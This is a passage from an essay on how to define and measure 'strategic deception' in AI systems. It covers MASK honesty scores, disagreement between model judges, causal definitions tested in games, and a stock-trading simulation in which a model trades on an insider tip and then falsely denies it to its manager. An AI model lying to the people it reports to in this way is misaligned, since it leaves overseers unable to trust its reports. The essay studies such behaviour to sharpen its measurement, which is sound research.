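The training data alone can't settle this. Smith and colleagues report that training on invented documents sometimes fails to produce the intended belief, especially when the claim is implausible. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many such documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed what it believed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that where researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true, honesty is "operationally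 undefined". The developer should therefore test the model's beliefs with both questions and tasks, such as planning a route.

### What each candidate predicts

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 27 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most, in 63 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that measured only accuracy would not have shown the decline in honesty.

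Some of the second correlation may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief can't lie, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about half the examples and lies in 60 per cent of those, while a large one has consistent beliefs about 90 per cent and lies in 40 per cent of those. The large model's overall rate is then higher, at 36 per cent against 30, although it lies less often when it has a consistent belief.

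MASK scores may also be a poor measure of how skilled a model is at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the impostor, and did not claim that MASK scores reliably predict win rates. A model can be good at deceiving people in a game and still tell the truth under pressure elsewhere.

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether their results depended on which model did the judging. They had three models apply the same ten written criteria to the same conversations, 120 for each system. The table shows the percentage of conversations that passed.

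| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

The choice of judge determines which system looks best. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 almost the same score, but they often disagreed about which conversations it failed. Of the 36 conversations that at least one judge marked as failures, both marked only 10. The detailed written rules did not produce the exactness that Carnap wanted or the agreement that the developer's last condition requires.

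Under the causal definition, a system that has no influence on a person's decision can't deceive them, because it can't intentionally cause that decision. Sahbane and colleagues tried training a system as though it had no such influence. This worked in the war game, but the system learned nothing in a game where it could score only by influencing another player's bet on a number that the system could see. In that game, giving honest information usually scored well, though misleading the player sometimes scored better. When they instead used the definition to reject deceptive strategies during training, the system learned to inform the other player honestly. The definition can therefore distinguish deceiving someone from helping them, which a ban on influence can't do. But their program checked every possible situation in two tiny games, which would be impossible for a conversation.

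### Counterexamples and repairs

The causal definition is too broad. Suppose a booking program offers a customer a discount on a train ticket to get her to buy it. She plans to visit a museum on Monday, wrongly believing it is open that day, and wouldn't buy the ticket if she knew it was closed. The program has no information about museums. It intentionally causes her decision, her false belief affects that decision, and the program doesn't share the belief. All three conditions hold, but the program hasn't deceived her.

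The developer should ask what she had assumed, rather than say, as a monster-barrer would, that the definition was never about things like selling tickets. She had assumed that the false belief depends on what the system does. If it doesn't, changing the system won't help. So she should add a condition that some honest alternative open to the system would have made the person less likely to act on the false claim. A program that knew the museum's hours could have mentioned them, so its silence might still be deceptive.

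Shkolnikov's work suggests another counterexample. In a well-known simulation, a model playing a stock trader may trade on an insider tip and then report to its manager. Shkolnikov proposes comparing the two ways its report could be false. Denying a trade it made protects its gains, while reporting a trade it didn't make gains it nothing, so a tendency to make only the false denial is evidence of deceit. But a program that always prints "I did not trade" would show the same pattern.

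To exclude that program, we have to change what a denial would achieve, for instance by telling the model that the manager has already seen the trading records. Shkolnikov sets a stronger requirement, that the model's tendency to mislead change with the advantage of misleading. In experiments on two families of open models, he found evidence that what the recipient knows can affect this tendency. He also found behaviour that looked deceptive without the mechanism that others might infer from it. The causal definition's test of intention leads to much the same experiment. This agreement is encouraging but weaker than the agreement among definitions of computability, which mathematicians proved cover the same functions.

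The guard is a harder case. When Smith and colleagues gave this MASK prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it described its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that everything was secure. MASK would score this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. Anyone could use the same excuse to dismiss any bad result. Applying the result to real use assumes that a model that says something false here would also do so to a real person. Smith and colleagues found that most of the models they asked judged most MASK prompts to be much less realistic than prompts from real users. The developer should therefore repeat the test with realistic requests before drawing conclusions about real use.

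After these repairs, she might say that a system strategically deceives a person about a false claim if

- the system doesn't believe the claim;
- it does something that makes the person more likely to act on the claim than an honest alternative would; and
- it would have been willing to take the honest alternative if the person's decision had been guaranteed anyway.

This definition covers failed attempts, because the person only has to become more likely to act on the claim. It excludes mistakes, coin tosses and the reflex about Alice. It is an open question whether two people would usually reach the same verdict, and they would first have to agree on what the honest alternative was.

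### What the definition loses

The definition leaves out habits that mislead people, including most flattery. If a consumer law adopted this definition, a company could defend a chatbot that regularly misled customers by arguing that the chatbot had no strategy. The agency needs the vaguer word "misleading", which lets a court deal with cases nobody foresaw.

It also ignores where an objective came from. Shkolnikov points out that the prompt in the trading simulation supplied the trader's role and objective, so a lie there doesn't show that the model developed a deceptive aim of its own. The developer can accept this limitation because a real manager would be misled either way, but she shouldn't present her results as evidence that a model developed deceptive aims of its own.

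The developer's definition also leaves out consent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes, describes deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood. Poker players accept that others will bluff, so a bluff isn't deception in that sense, but it does meet the developer's definition. Consent matters in the constitution because the constitution has to guide a model's conduct. The developer can leave consent out as long as nobody assumes that every deception she finds is wrong.

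### Getting others to use it

Researchers already say "strategic deception", so the developer doesn't need to coin a term, but she should state her definition beside every result. Shi and colleagues propose a reporting template for new work on deception, and Fogliato and colleagues attach a written specification to each rate. Adding a few lines to the template or the specification would be easier than persuading everyone to change how they use "deception".

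She should also expect resistance, because companies have an incentive to prefer definitions that require proof that a model acted strategically, and their critics have an incentive to prefer definitions that don't. Keeping two terms, each with its own purpose, gives them less to disagree about. Developers also already try to raise honesty scores, so she should keep some tests that nobody optimises for. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, reports raising one model's MASK score from 54 to 81 per cent by altering its internal activity.

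### Signs of failure

Each failure that philosophers have catalogued has a sign the developer can look for as she works.

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed subject | Nobody can state the original worry in the new terms | Restate the worry and see whether it still makes sense |
| Premature formalization | Many definitions meet the conditions, and the author picks the most elegant | Try the definition on three very different uses |
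| Language-dependence | Verdicts change with the choice of basic terms, questions or judge | Repeat the work with another reasonable choice |
| Monster-barring | Each counterexample leads to a new exclusion | Name the step in the argument that requires the exclusion |
| Reliance on unstable intuitions | Verdicts change with the order or wording of the cases | Reorder and reword the cases, and ask people outside the field |
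| Loss of useful vagueness | Someone can obey the definition and still do the harm | Ask who relies on the old word, and for what |
| Non-adoption | Readers keep taking the term in its old sense | Have outsiders apply it to a few cases and compare their answers |
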